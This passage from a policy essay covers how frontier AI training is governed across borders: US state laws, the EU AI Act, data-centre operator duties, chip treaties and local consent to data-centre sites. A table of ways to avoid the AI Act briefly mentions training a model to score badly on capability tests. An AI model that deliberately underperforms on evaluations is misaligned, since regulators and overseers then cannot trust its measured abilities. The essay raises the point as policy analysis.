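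A company that moves its cluster abroad is still subject to these laws if it serves people in those states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so it covers a model trained in Johor and sold in Buffalo. Splitting a training run across sites could bring a company under more laws, since one site in New York would make the model partly developed there.

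The laws mostly make companies publish and report. California's SB 53 gives developers four main duties, according to Mayer Brown (2025): they must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In New York, the legislature says it intends "to create more transparency" in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

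Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, an independent auditor checks whether the company has followed its published framework and the law's other requirements, but does not decide whether it should have trained the model. The same text requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models they use only internally.

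Under one clause, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This looks more like a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the text contains no grounds for the state to reject a complete one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The public has little part in this. People in Illinois can report an incident, but only the attorney general can sue for most violations, and incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Disclosure does not give voters a veto over training, though it might help them decide whether to demand one.

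The penalties are small too. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). In the Carnegie study's model, a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $59 million a month, so a $1 million fine costs about as much as half a day's delay. Such fines give a company no reason to leave the state, which supports Abiri's view that modest safety rules don't drive companies away. They would also do little to stop a company determined to go ahead.

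OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard because developers sell their models across the country. The federal government could still override it. In December 2025 the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state laws, though Crowell & Moring doubts that the commission could do this without clearer authority from Congress.

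### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to the sale and use of AI in Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act covers a company anywhere in the world if it places an AI system on the Union's market or if people in the Union use the system's output. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, normally counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission and take on extra documentation and cybersecurity duties.

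The provider does not need permission to train, and the neighbours of its clusters have no say. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it and order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act's highest fines are 7% of worldwide revenue, but the limit for general-purpose models is 3%. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that would be $1.2 billion, which is more than the loss in the Carnegie model from delaying a 100-megawatt site by a year.

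The Act covers training abroad indirectly. The provider must document how it trained the model, including the computing power and energy used, and publish a summary of the training data. It must also have a policy for complying with European copyright law. The Act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever the model was trained, but Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether European copyright law covers machine learning outside the EU. A company might therefore train abroad to weaken a copyright claim and still sell the model in Europe.

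Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites on Europe's technology lag, describes how European rules spread to companies elsewhere, which she calls the Brussels effect. One of her conditions for this effect is that the target of a rule can't easily leave. Consumers meet this condition, as Anderljung and colleagues noted of people who use AI models. Capital often doesn't, since a bank can book its business in another country and a builder can put its cluster there. A host's veto applies to capital, whereas a sales rule reaches the company through its consumers.

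A company facing a host's veto weighs the host's terms against the cost of another site, whereas one facing a sales rule leaves only if the yearly cost of compliance exceeds R, its yearly profit from that market. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into line with the Act. A frontier developer will probably spend more, but if it makes a profit of €1 billion a year in Europe, compliance would have to cost more than 2,500 times that estimate every year before leaving made sense. R is tiny for a small place such as Coweta County, which has about 110,000 registered voters, so an AI company would lose very little by no longer selling there.

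Two Italian cases show how much depends on R. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with age checks and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their personal data in training. Italy had thus influenced training done in the United States without hosting any of it. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The order blocked DeepSeek's service, but the company kept training models, and Italians could still download the ones it had published.

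Bradford's theory also requires that a company can't easily keep separate versions of its product for each market. AI companies meet this condition only partly. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so safety measures built into the first one tend to reach everyone. But a company can easily withhold a finished model from one region, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to release some of its image-reading models in the European Union. Europeans were less exposed to those models through Meta's own products, but Meta had trained the models anyway.

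Other governments may also borrow European rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would make agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements one way for a developer to qualify for protection from liability.

### Ways around the AI Act

Yew and colleagues collect ways in which a company could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, a practice known as "avoision". They compare it with the response of seed producers to European rules on genetically modified crops. The producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". The following routes matter most for large models, though the last column goes beyond their analysis:

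| Route | What the company does | How much it would help a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human intermediary | Runs the AI outside the Union and has a person there turn its output into a decision about Europeans | Little for a chatbot, since users want the output itself |
| Location | Trains or stores data abroad | May weaken copyright claims, but other duties remain if it sells in the Union |
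| Research exemption | Presents commercial work as research | A good deal, until the company sells the model |
| Open-source exemption | Publishes the model under a free licence | Little, because models with systemic risk don't qualify for the main exemption |
| Computing threshold | Copies a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or trains on scattered devices so that nobody can easily measure the total | Possibly a good deal |
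| Poor test scores | Chooses unflattering tests, or trains the model to do badly on them | Little for a model already above the computing threshold |

The last route resembles Volkswagen's software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Yew and colleagues wrote when companies were only beginning to respond to the Act, so most of these routes are predictions. They acknowledge that there was little evidence of avoidance.

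A company can avoid the Act more simply by training a model abroad and using it only for its own research, without ever selling it in Europe. The EU's power over sales to European customers would not help it prevent theft of the model or harm the model causes inside the company. The Illinois duty to report on internal use covers part of this gap, but a summary every three months is a weak check on a model that already exists.

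### Duties on data-centre operators

Many AI companies rent chips from other firms, so governments could also regulate those firms. Heim and colleagues propose that they verify who their customers are, record how much computing each one uses, report the largest jobs and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already have a similar duty to check passengers' identities and refuse to let some people board.

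Operators already have some of the necessary information. They can tell from billing records and hardware performance data how much computing a customer has used, and can probably distinguish a large training run from inference. They can't tell from these records what the training data was or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. They would need access to the customer's code and data for that, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without disclosing anything else.

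These duties provide information but do not, by themselves, require consent. A government could require it by making the operator refuse any large training run without a permit, much as an airline turns away a passenger without a visa. The government would decide who received a permit and could penalize an operator that hosted a run without one.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a partial step toward this kind of consent. It called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 also includes customer checks, but it doesn't give anyone a vote on a training run.

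A serious weakness is that a company can split a run between operators. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs roughly 29,000 of these chips. If a company rented 1,460 of them from each of 20 operators, each operator would see about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Someone would have to add up the records of all 20 to notice the run, and the company could still hide it by renting under different names.

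A report filed after a run on a very large cluster would arrive too late for anyone to refuse the run. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, so using the whole cluster, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days at the same efficiency. SpaceXAI also operates Colossus 2 for its own use, which is why Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that supply their own computing.

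### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

A group of countries can refuse together, but it still has to deal with countries outside the group. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol faced this problem when they agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. If only some countries cut production, factories could move to the others.

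The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to refuse certain products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions if it showed that it was following the treaty's limits.

These limits made it more expensive to stay outside as more countries joined. Suppose a government would gain H a year by allowing what the treaty forbids, and would lose S if every other country cut off the relevant trade. If members account for a share m of that trade, their restrictions cost the government m × S, so it stays outside as long as

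H > m × S.

With H at $2 billion and S at $10 billion, the government gains by staying outside until members account for a fifth of the trade. The negotiators made sure that m would be large from the start by requiring ratification by at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, before the treaty could take effect.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade limits probably helped, but they weren't the only reason. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after the members agreed to create the fund. Chemical companies had also found substitutes they could sell at a profit. A treaty on AI training would have to offer similar incentives for governments that had hoped to earn money from clusters.

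The ozone negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The treaty's members later decided this was impractical because customs officers couldn't tell which boards had been cleaned that way. In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries' AI rules. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified ones. Customs officers would face a similar difficulty here, since it would be hard to tell whether a factory had used a forbidden model to design a chair.

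Chips are much easier to control at the border. Belfield proposes an international AI agency to set standards for frontier training and check that members follow them, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country until the agency had found that country compliant. A country that joined late or corrected a violation could regain access. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without international safeguards.

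He argues that chips suit such a system better than nuclear goods do. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an advanced chip are each done by only one to three companies. Stockpiling can't protect a country for long, because chips become outdated within a few years. In the inequality above, a few chip-producing countries could bring m close to 1 on the first day.

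The chip limits would also reduce the number of feasible hosts, because a country without legal access to chips isn't one even if it is willing. If 36 of the 41 hosts in the earlier example joined a treaty and refused, a builder would still have a 23% chance that at least one of the other five would agree. The chance of finding a feasible host would be lower if any of those five couldn't legally get chips. Belfield calls a country that might advertise lax rules a "compute haven", and asks why chip-producing countries would supply a country that undercut their own regulation.

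The nuclear precedent also shows that powerful outsiders can win exemptions. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from some of their restrictions at Washington's urging. A chips agreement would face similar pressure over the UAE, which has money and close ties to American companies. China would be even harder to exclude, because it makes its own chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies alone.

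### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals aim to prevent some training altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could develop it safely and there was strong public support. This makes public consent an explicit condition, but the statement includes no way to measure that support or respond to a country that went ahead.

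A month later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and have inspectors verify how members used them. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips, and as a last resort members could use force against a dangerous project. The Montreal Protocol treats non-members far less harshly. The draft's supporters argue that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so a treaty could allow no exceptions. Readers who doubt that premise have little reason to accept a treaty that risks war over a data centre.

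The American moratorium bill of March 2026 is milder and could take effect without a treaty. Its export clause resembles the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that comply. The bill is the only one of these proposals that would require local approval of data centres. The two international drafts leave consent to governments, so a government could sign either and still impose a permitted cluster on an unwilling town.

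### When the company moves

The designs respond differently when a company tries to get away from them:

| Design | Cluster moves to another country | Company moves its headquarters | Company splits the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state authorisation | Still applies | May lapse | Still applies if the law adds up all the sites |
| Market access | Still applies if the company sells there | Still applies if the company sells there | Still applies if the law adds up all the sites |
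| Operator duties | Lapse unless the new operator has the same duties | Still apply to the operator | Fail unless operators combine their records |
| Agreement among hosts | Applies in every member country | Applies in every member country | Applies to the parts in member countries |

The obvious weakness of home-state authorisation is that a company can move its headquarters. In 2025 the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore within months. Manus built software on top of other companies' models, so it had no giant clusters of its own. A frontier developer could also move its headquarters without moving its clusters, but much of its value lies in its researchers, many of whom would not want to emigrate.

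One way to close this gap comes from tax law. Since 2004 the United States has treated many companies that move their legal home abroad as American if their former shareholders still own at least 80% of the new company. A training law could use a similar test, or could cover any company that sold its models in the country. To escape the law, a company would then have to change enough of its ownership or stop selling in the country, as well as move.

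### Objections and replies

A foreign government may object to a home state regulating a cluster on foreign land. The home state can reply that it is regulating its own company, as the United States does when it punishes American firms for paying bribes abroad. This is a good answer when the home state forbids a training run, but a weaker one when it approves a run that the host has refused. A fair system would require consent from both states, so that neither could override the other's refusal.

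Retaliation is a more practical danger. In 2012 the European Union began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts over other countries. The Union's highest court upheld the rule, but China held back orders for Airbus aircraft and Congress authorised the American government to bar its airlines from taking part. The Union soon suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. So even a large market's rule may not survive retaliation. Retaliating against a treaty is harder because a country would have to confront all the members at once. This is one reason to prefer joint action, even when a single market could act faster.

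Local residents could lose power under all of these designs. The engrossed text of the Illinois act makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State" and takes it away from cities. California's law overrides local rules on frontier developers adopted after 1 January 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. An Illinois city could probably still refuse a building because of its noise or water use, since that would be ordinary zoning, but it could not refuse one because of the model. The reply is that a city never had much power over the model, because the company could train it elsewhere. Moving the decision about the model to a state or country lets many more of the affected people take part, if the law gives them a vote or a representative. Most people exposed to an American model would still have no say, since about 96% of the world's people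 live outside the United States.

The home government may also be too friendly to its own companies. It collects their taxes, may want their models for its armed forces, and doesn't want a foreign rival to win. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's judgment, but after the second crash many grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European regulators then insisted on their own review before the aircraft could fly again. A second regulator that doesn't share the home state's interests would be a sensible protection for AI too, and a large market such as the European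 Union could provide one.

Finally, strict rules might encourage companies or governments to train models in secret. Illegal production also happened under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and later measurements traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. A training run doesn't release a gas that would reveal it, but inspectors could at least find a large cluster by satellite.

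They would then need to know what was running inside. Belfield describes a proposal to send unpredictable questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Companies should be more willing to accept this check because it would reveal nothing about the content of their work. However, it covers only chips that inspectors know about. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, such as a company using an unapproved model internally, among the main difficulties of enforcing its scheme. It recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees may be the first to know about such deployment.

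Secrecy will become easier if dangerous models need less computing power or if companies can train them across many small sites. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that either change would greatly weaken the case for his proposals. Google's tests of training across separate groups of chips came out in 2026.

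## What a local vote can still decide

No American or European law on AI companies gives people living near a cluster a vote on it. For now, they can vote only locally, on the site. If the builder goes elsewhere, whether that vote achieves anything depends partly on what the voters wanted from it.

### Whether relocation defeats consent

A town that refuses a cluster still decides what its residents will live beside, even if the cluster is then built elsewhere. The town can defend its refusal on the grounds that its residents had a right to make that decision, and that another town may make its own choice.

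This defence needs three premises. The people who vote must bear most of the burden, and the next host must be as free to refuse as they were. The purpose of consent must be to give people authority over their surroundings, whatever happens to the total number of clusters. If all three hold, even a leakage rate of 100% would not count against the veto. Kristin Wade in Coweta County, for example, wants Project Sail on industrial land, so moving it to such a site would give her what she asked for.

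Environmental-justice scholars, who study why some groups live beside more pollution than others, have good evidence that communities are not equally free to refuse unwanted sites. In 1983 the sociologist Robert Bullard published a survey of Houston's waste sites. All five of the city's own landfills and six of its eight incinerators stood in Black neighbourhoods, although only about a quarter of Houston's residents were Black. Bullard argued that when better-connected neighbourhoods objected, officials turned to Black ones. A year later, consultants to California's waste board reported that the neighbourhoods least likely to resist an incinerator tended to have older, poorer residents with little formal education.

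Vicki Been, a law professor, later re-examined the Houston data and found that part of the pattern developed after the sites opened, as the neighbourhoods around them changed. Even a fair vote on a site would not prevent those later changes.

A critic can reply that a refusal may only pass the burden to people with less power to refuse. This is true of a particular cluster only if the refusal caused the move, the second host lacked the power to refuse rather than wanting the revenue more, and its residents are worse off even after any payment. There is little evidence on whether this happens with data centres, and nobody appears to have compared the towns that refused projects with the towns that received them.

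Some officials seem to treat a lack of neighbours as a kind of consent. *What Shapiro's New Data Center Order Does — and Doesn't* (Meyer, 2026) quotes Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Pennsylvania's governor, on parts of the state with one house per square mile. He said a data centre might make sense there and "nobody would care". Such a site probably would harm fewer people, since only about three houses would lie within a mile of it. But three households are too few to win a local vote, and Robinson would have to ask them to find out whether they cared.

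If one town's refusal shifts the burden onto weaker people in a second town, it would be better to give the second town the same powers than to force the first to accept. Forcing the first to accept would leave the second just as unable to refuse the next builder. The AI Now Institute argues for statewide protections partly because builders may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. Honor the Earth and other Indigenous groups have called for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands, which could give tribal governments time to write their own rules before builders make offers.

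Residents who refused a cluster because they feared the model have a weaker defence, since moving the training does not make them safer, however freely the new host agreed. This objection assumes only that leakage is close to complete and that the danger doesn't depend on where the training happens. The residents could still say that they did not want to take part, much as someone may turn down a job at an arms factory knowing that another person will take it. That is a respectable reason at any leakage rate, but it concerns their own conduct. Most of the refusals of 2026 were about noise, water and bills, so the town's defence covers most of them, provided the next host can refuse too.

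### Delay, concessions and political pressure

A refusal can also have value when the project survives it. In August 2026, the supervisors of Upper Merion, a township outside Philadelphia, unanimously rejected a campus of five data centres. In October the developer, Brian O'Neill, withdrew his zoning appeals, according to PhillyVoice's *Data center developers withdraw applications for King of Prussia project amid lawsuits* (2026). Residents celebrated, but his lawsuits against the township continue. He argues that its stricter zoning rules don't apply to him because he filed his plans days before the township formally adopted the rules.

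O'Neill's lawyer told Philadelphia Magazine that his client had changed tactics but was not dropping the plan (*Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?*, 2026). O'Neill also has a smaller data centre pending at a former steel mill in Plymouth Township, in the same county. He may have wanted both, so the Plymouth project is not necessarily a replacement. Upper Merion's only certain gain so far is a delay.

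Residents of Lane Cove, a suburb of Sydney, achieved more with less formal power. Goodman Group, an Australian property company, had planned a data centre called Project Mars within a few minutes' walk of homes and a public school. The school's parents' association and the local council objected, and Goodman withdrew its application in late September 2026. Wright and Flynn report in *Sydney data centre plan scrapped by developer after community backlash* that Goodman cited community feedback and changes in state and federal policy since planning began in March 2025. The company had put the development cost at A$443.8 million.

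Lina Tayara, an industry consultant, writes in Arab News that Goodman had conceded days earlier that it lacked a "social license", meaning public acceptance. We can't tell from the company's own explanation how much influence the residents had and how much the new policies had, but the policies were themselves partly a response to residents. The state of Victoria, for example, had recently banned data centres in residential areas after a similar backlash.

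The withdrawal is little evidence of whether blocked capacity moves elsewhere. Goodman is already building a 90-megawatt data centre in the next suburb, according to Information Age's *Controversial Sydney data centre plan scrapped* (2026), but it did not start that project in response to Lane Cove's objection. If Goodman later enlarges that data centre or builds another elsewhere in Sydney, some of the lost capacity will have moved.

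Hess (2026) reports in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* that, after the American midterms, OpenAI pledged to prevent its data centres from affecting communities' resources. The pledge covers what a cluster consumes, which is what voters complained about, but it gives them no say in what OpenAI trains. A town also can't enforce the pledge unless someone turns it into a contract. Hess adds that Nvidia is turning to retrofits of small existing buildings. These may need no rezoning and could fall below local size limits, so the neighbours might never get a vote.

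The most lasting result of a local vote may be the pressure it puts on higher governments. In the summer of 2025 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced a $20 billion Amazon project and promised that his state would win the race for AI supremacy. By August 2026, when a Heatmap poll found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their neighbourhoods, he was running for re-election and had changed course. His opponent accused him of flip-flopping, but the change strengthened the position of every municipality in the state, including those that had never held a protest.

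### How Pennsylvania's order works

*Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), which Shapiro signed on 18 August, covers new state permit applications for data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Shapiro said the state would not approve any project that the local community had not approved, according to CBS News' *Shapiro issues executive order putting guardrails on data centers*. A developer follows one of two procedures, depending on whether it chooses to sign a binding agreement with the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP).

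| | Developer signs | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| State review | Can begin before local approval | Begins only after local approval and any water authorisations |
| State permits | Issued one at a time, after local approval | None until the DEP has reviewed every application |
| Public meetings | Extra meetings beyond those the law requires | Only those the law requires |
| Offer of a benefit agreement to the municipality and county | Required | Voluntary |
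| Exemption from the 6% sales tax on equipment | Available | Unavailable |

The exemption is a strong incentive. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, it would save the buyer $1.8 billion, so taxpayers are paying for part of what the state gets.

Municipal officials decide whether to approve a project under their zoning and land-development rules. In *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, the environmental groups Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture point out that the order gives residents no referendum and municipalities no general veto. Pennsylvania law also requires each municipality to allow every kind of land use somewhere. A township can reject a plan that breaks its rules, but it can't keep out every data centre.

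The order improves the timing by putting the local decision first. Before, developers could get a state permit and begin moving earth before a township had decided on zoning, and Meyer reports that officials then felt pressure to approve work already under way. But a township may have made its zoning decision before residents knew about any project. Newport Township changed its zoning in April to allow data centres "by right", which means officials generally can't refuse an application that meets the rules. Hundreds of residents came to object months later, after the township had approved 15 permits for a campus. Times Leader's *Rep. Ryncavage outlines potential legal challenge to Newport Twp. data center zoning* describes a dispute over whether the April notice was clear enough about what was at stake. The township's lawyer says it met all its obligations.

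Officials may also have to decide with little information. If the developer hasn't signed an agreement, the municipality votes without any input from the DEP's environmental review, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*. The order forbids state agencies to sign non-disclosure agreements about data centres, but municipal and county officials still can. Residents may attend a state hearing later, but it is limited in scope. At a November hearing on a project in South Whitehall Township, the DEP could consider testimony only on two water permits, according to its *DEP to Host Public Meeting and Hearing on proposed Project Atlas* (2026).

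After a refusal, a developer can revise the plan, go to court or leave. Pennsylvania's planning code gives developers an unusual argument in court, because a plan can count as "deemed approved" if the municipality fails to issue a proper written decision within 90 days. In Jessup, a borough near Scranton, a developer claimed deemed approval after the planning commission rejected its six-building campus. WVIA's *Lackawanna County judge denies appeal in Jessup data center case* (2026) reports that a judge ruled for Jessup in October 2026, finding that the developer had restarted the clock by twice submitting substantially changed plans. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move* (2026) reports that neighbours of a proposed data centre in Muncy Township are now challenging a deemed approval. A municipality's failure to respond,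 or even a badly written refusal, can therefore count as approval, which is the opposite of the Basel Convention's rule.

Shapiro or a later governor can also easily rescind the order, and residents can't use it to sue the state if the DEP ignores it. It doesn't require anyone to tell the next township about a refusal. Robinson writes in *DEP Update* that it doesn't apply to related infrastructure that is not itself a data centre, which might include a power plant next door.

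*Shapiro’s pivot* (Malone, 2026) reported that by late October, none of the projects the state had once promised to speed up had accepted the new standards. The DEP announced the first four agreements on 4 December, three with Amazon and one with QTS (PA Environment Digest, *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers*, 2026). All four projects already had their local approvals, and Amazon had received one of those approvals in 2024. The agreements show that large builders will accept state terms, but they don't show what happens when a township rejects a project.

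Some of the terms are substantial. Amazon will pay $300 million over five years to reduce other customers' electricity costs, and two of the four sites will get their power from new generation. The penalty is much weaker, at $25,000 a day for any violation, according to Times Leader's *LEGISLATIVE ROUNDUP*. In the Carnegie study's model, a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site almost $2 million a day, so a company could lose far more by stopping to fix a violation than by paying the fine. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's template had proposed $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy promises, or at least $2.5 million a day for the same site. The DEP can also withdraw permits, which would deter a company more if it believed the state would do it.

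### Terms for a cluster that can move

A host willing to accept a cluster can set terms that account for the builder's ability to move elsewhere, but it may need a separate contract to do so. Power the Valley, a campaign in Lycoming County, says in its draft *Community Benefit Agreement* that Pennsylvania's planning code forbids municipalities to demand money through zoning. A township that has already allowed data centres by right has little to offer in exchange for such a contract.

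A vote on a cluster should include everyone who bears its local burdens, because noise and fumes cross municipal boundaries. Otherwise a builder can put the cluster at the edge of a willing town, where people in the next town hear it but have no vote. Pennsylvania's template requires developers to consult adjoining jurisdictions but doesn't let those jurisdictions refuse. However, if 300 households live near the site and 40,000 people vote, the majority can take the tax revenue and leave those households with the noise. Requiring a majority among both the nearby households and the wider electorate would protect the households, but it would also let 151 of them block the project. The regional grid that includes Pennsylvania serves more than 67 million people, and rules on who pays for new power can protect their electricity bills better than a vote on each site could.

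**Disclosure of the workload and the user.** Residents can't consent to an AI training cluster if they think they are approving cloud storage. Pennsylvania will require operating data centres to report their purpose each year, along with the parent company of the operator or of anyone using at least half the capacity. These reports begin in July 2027 and cover only sites already operating, so they come after the vote. A company that rents a third of a site to train models might not appear in them. Many developers don't have a tenant when they apply, so a host could approve the building but withhold permission to switch it on until the developer names one. The host should also require an outside check of the workload, since a town clerk can't tell training from inference by looking at the building.

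**A host can require a second vote when the chips or their use change.** Replacement chips may draw more power or train a much more capable model. Under Pennsylvania's template, a new tenant takes over the old tenant's duties, but the community isn't asked to consent again. A model agreement from the civil-rights organisation NAACP goes further. Neither side may transfer its obligations without the other's written consent, and the agreement lasts until the site closes. Mining countries often gained bargaining power after a mine was built, but a cluster's host may not, so it should settle the terms before construction. It could limit the second vote to large changes, such as a 20% rise in power demand or a switch from storage to training, so that routine repairs don't require one.

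A local vote can still decide whether a company must post financial security against leaving early. If the company moves its chips elsewhere, other customers may have to pay for the substation it leaves behind. Tayara reports that Wisconsin is requiring Oracle to post about $7 billion in collateral to protect households, an amount that can fall as the company pays its share. If a utility spends $200 million on a site and recovers it evenly over 14 years, $129 million is still outstanding after five years, and the security should cover at least that. The guarantee has to come from a bank or the parent company, because a subsidiary that owns only an empty building can't pay.

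A builder whose project has been refused should have to tell the next community it approaches who refused it, why, and what terms it had offered. A poorer county could then ask for terms at least as good, and wouldn't have to pay for the same noise study again. Pennsylvania's public map of proposed data centres would be a good place to publish these notices. The next community might copy a hasty refusal without thinking, so the notice should include the builder's reply.

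### When a host can afford to ask

Builders will object that terms like these drive them away, and some could. But the terms differ greatly in cost, and those with the largest sums attached are not always the most expensive.

Disclosure and notice cost a builder little money, although a company may dislike revealing its plans to rivals. Financial security is also cheap for a company with good credit. If a bank charged 1% a year to guarantee $150 million, the fee would be $1.5 million a year. A speculative developer might not find a bank willing to provide the guarantee, but a county loses little when that developer leaves. A wider vote could cost much more if the county held it after every other approval and delayed the project by months. A county that wants a second electorate should have both electorates vote on the same day.

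Fresh consent is the hardest term for a builder to accept. At Epoch AI's prices, everything except the computing hardware at a 100-megawatt site costs about $1.4 billion, and a lender would worry that a vote could make that investment worthless. With a 10% chance of refusal and no other use for the site, the expected loss would be $140 million. The risk is much smaller if a refusal blocks only the change and the company can keep operating as before. A host that fears the next model may find this compromise too weak, because the company could train that model elsewhere.

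A host can ask for the most when it can supply power much sooner than its rivals and the builder already has a customer waiting. It can also ask for more if neighbouring hosts want the same terms, because the builder then gains less by moving. A county with cheap land but no spare power is in a much weaker position, and if it badly needs the revenue it may accept almost anything. A state could help by requiring disclosure, financial security and notice in every county, while leaving each county to negotiate the money. Even the poorest county could then learn who would use a cluster without having to give up the cluster.
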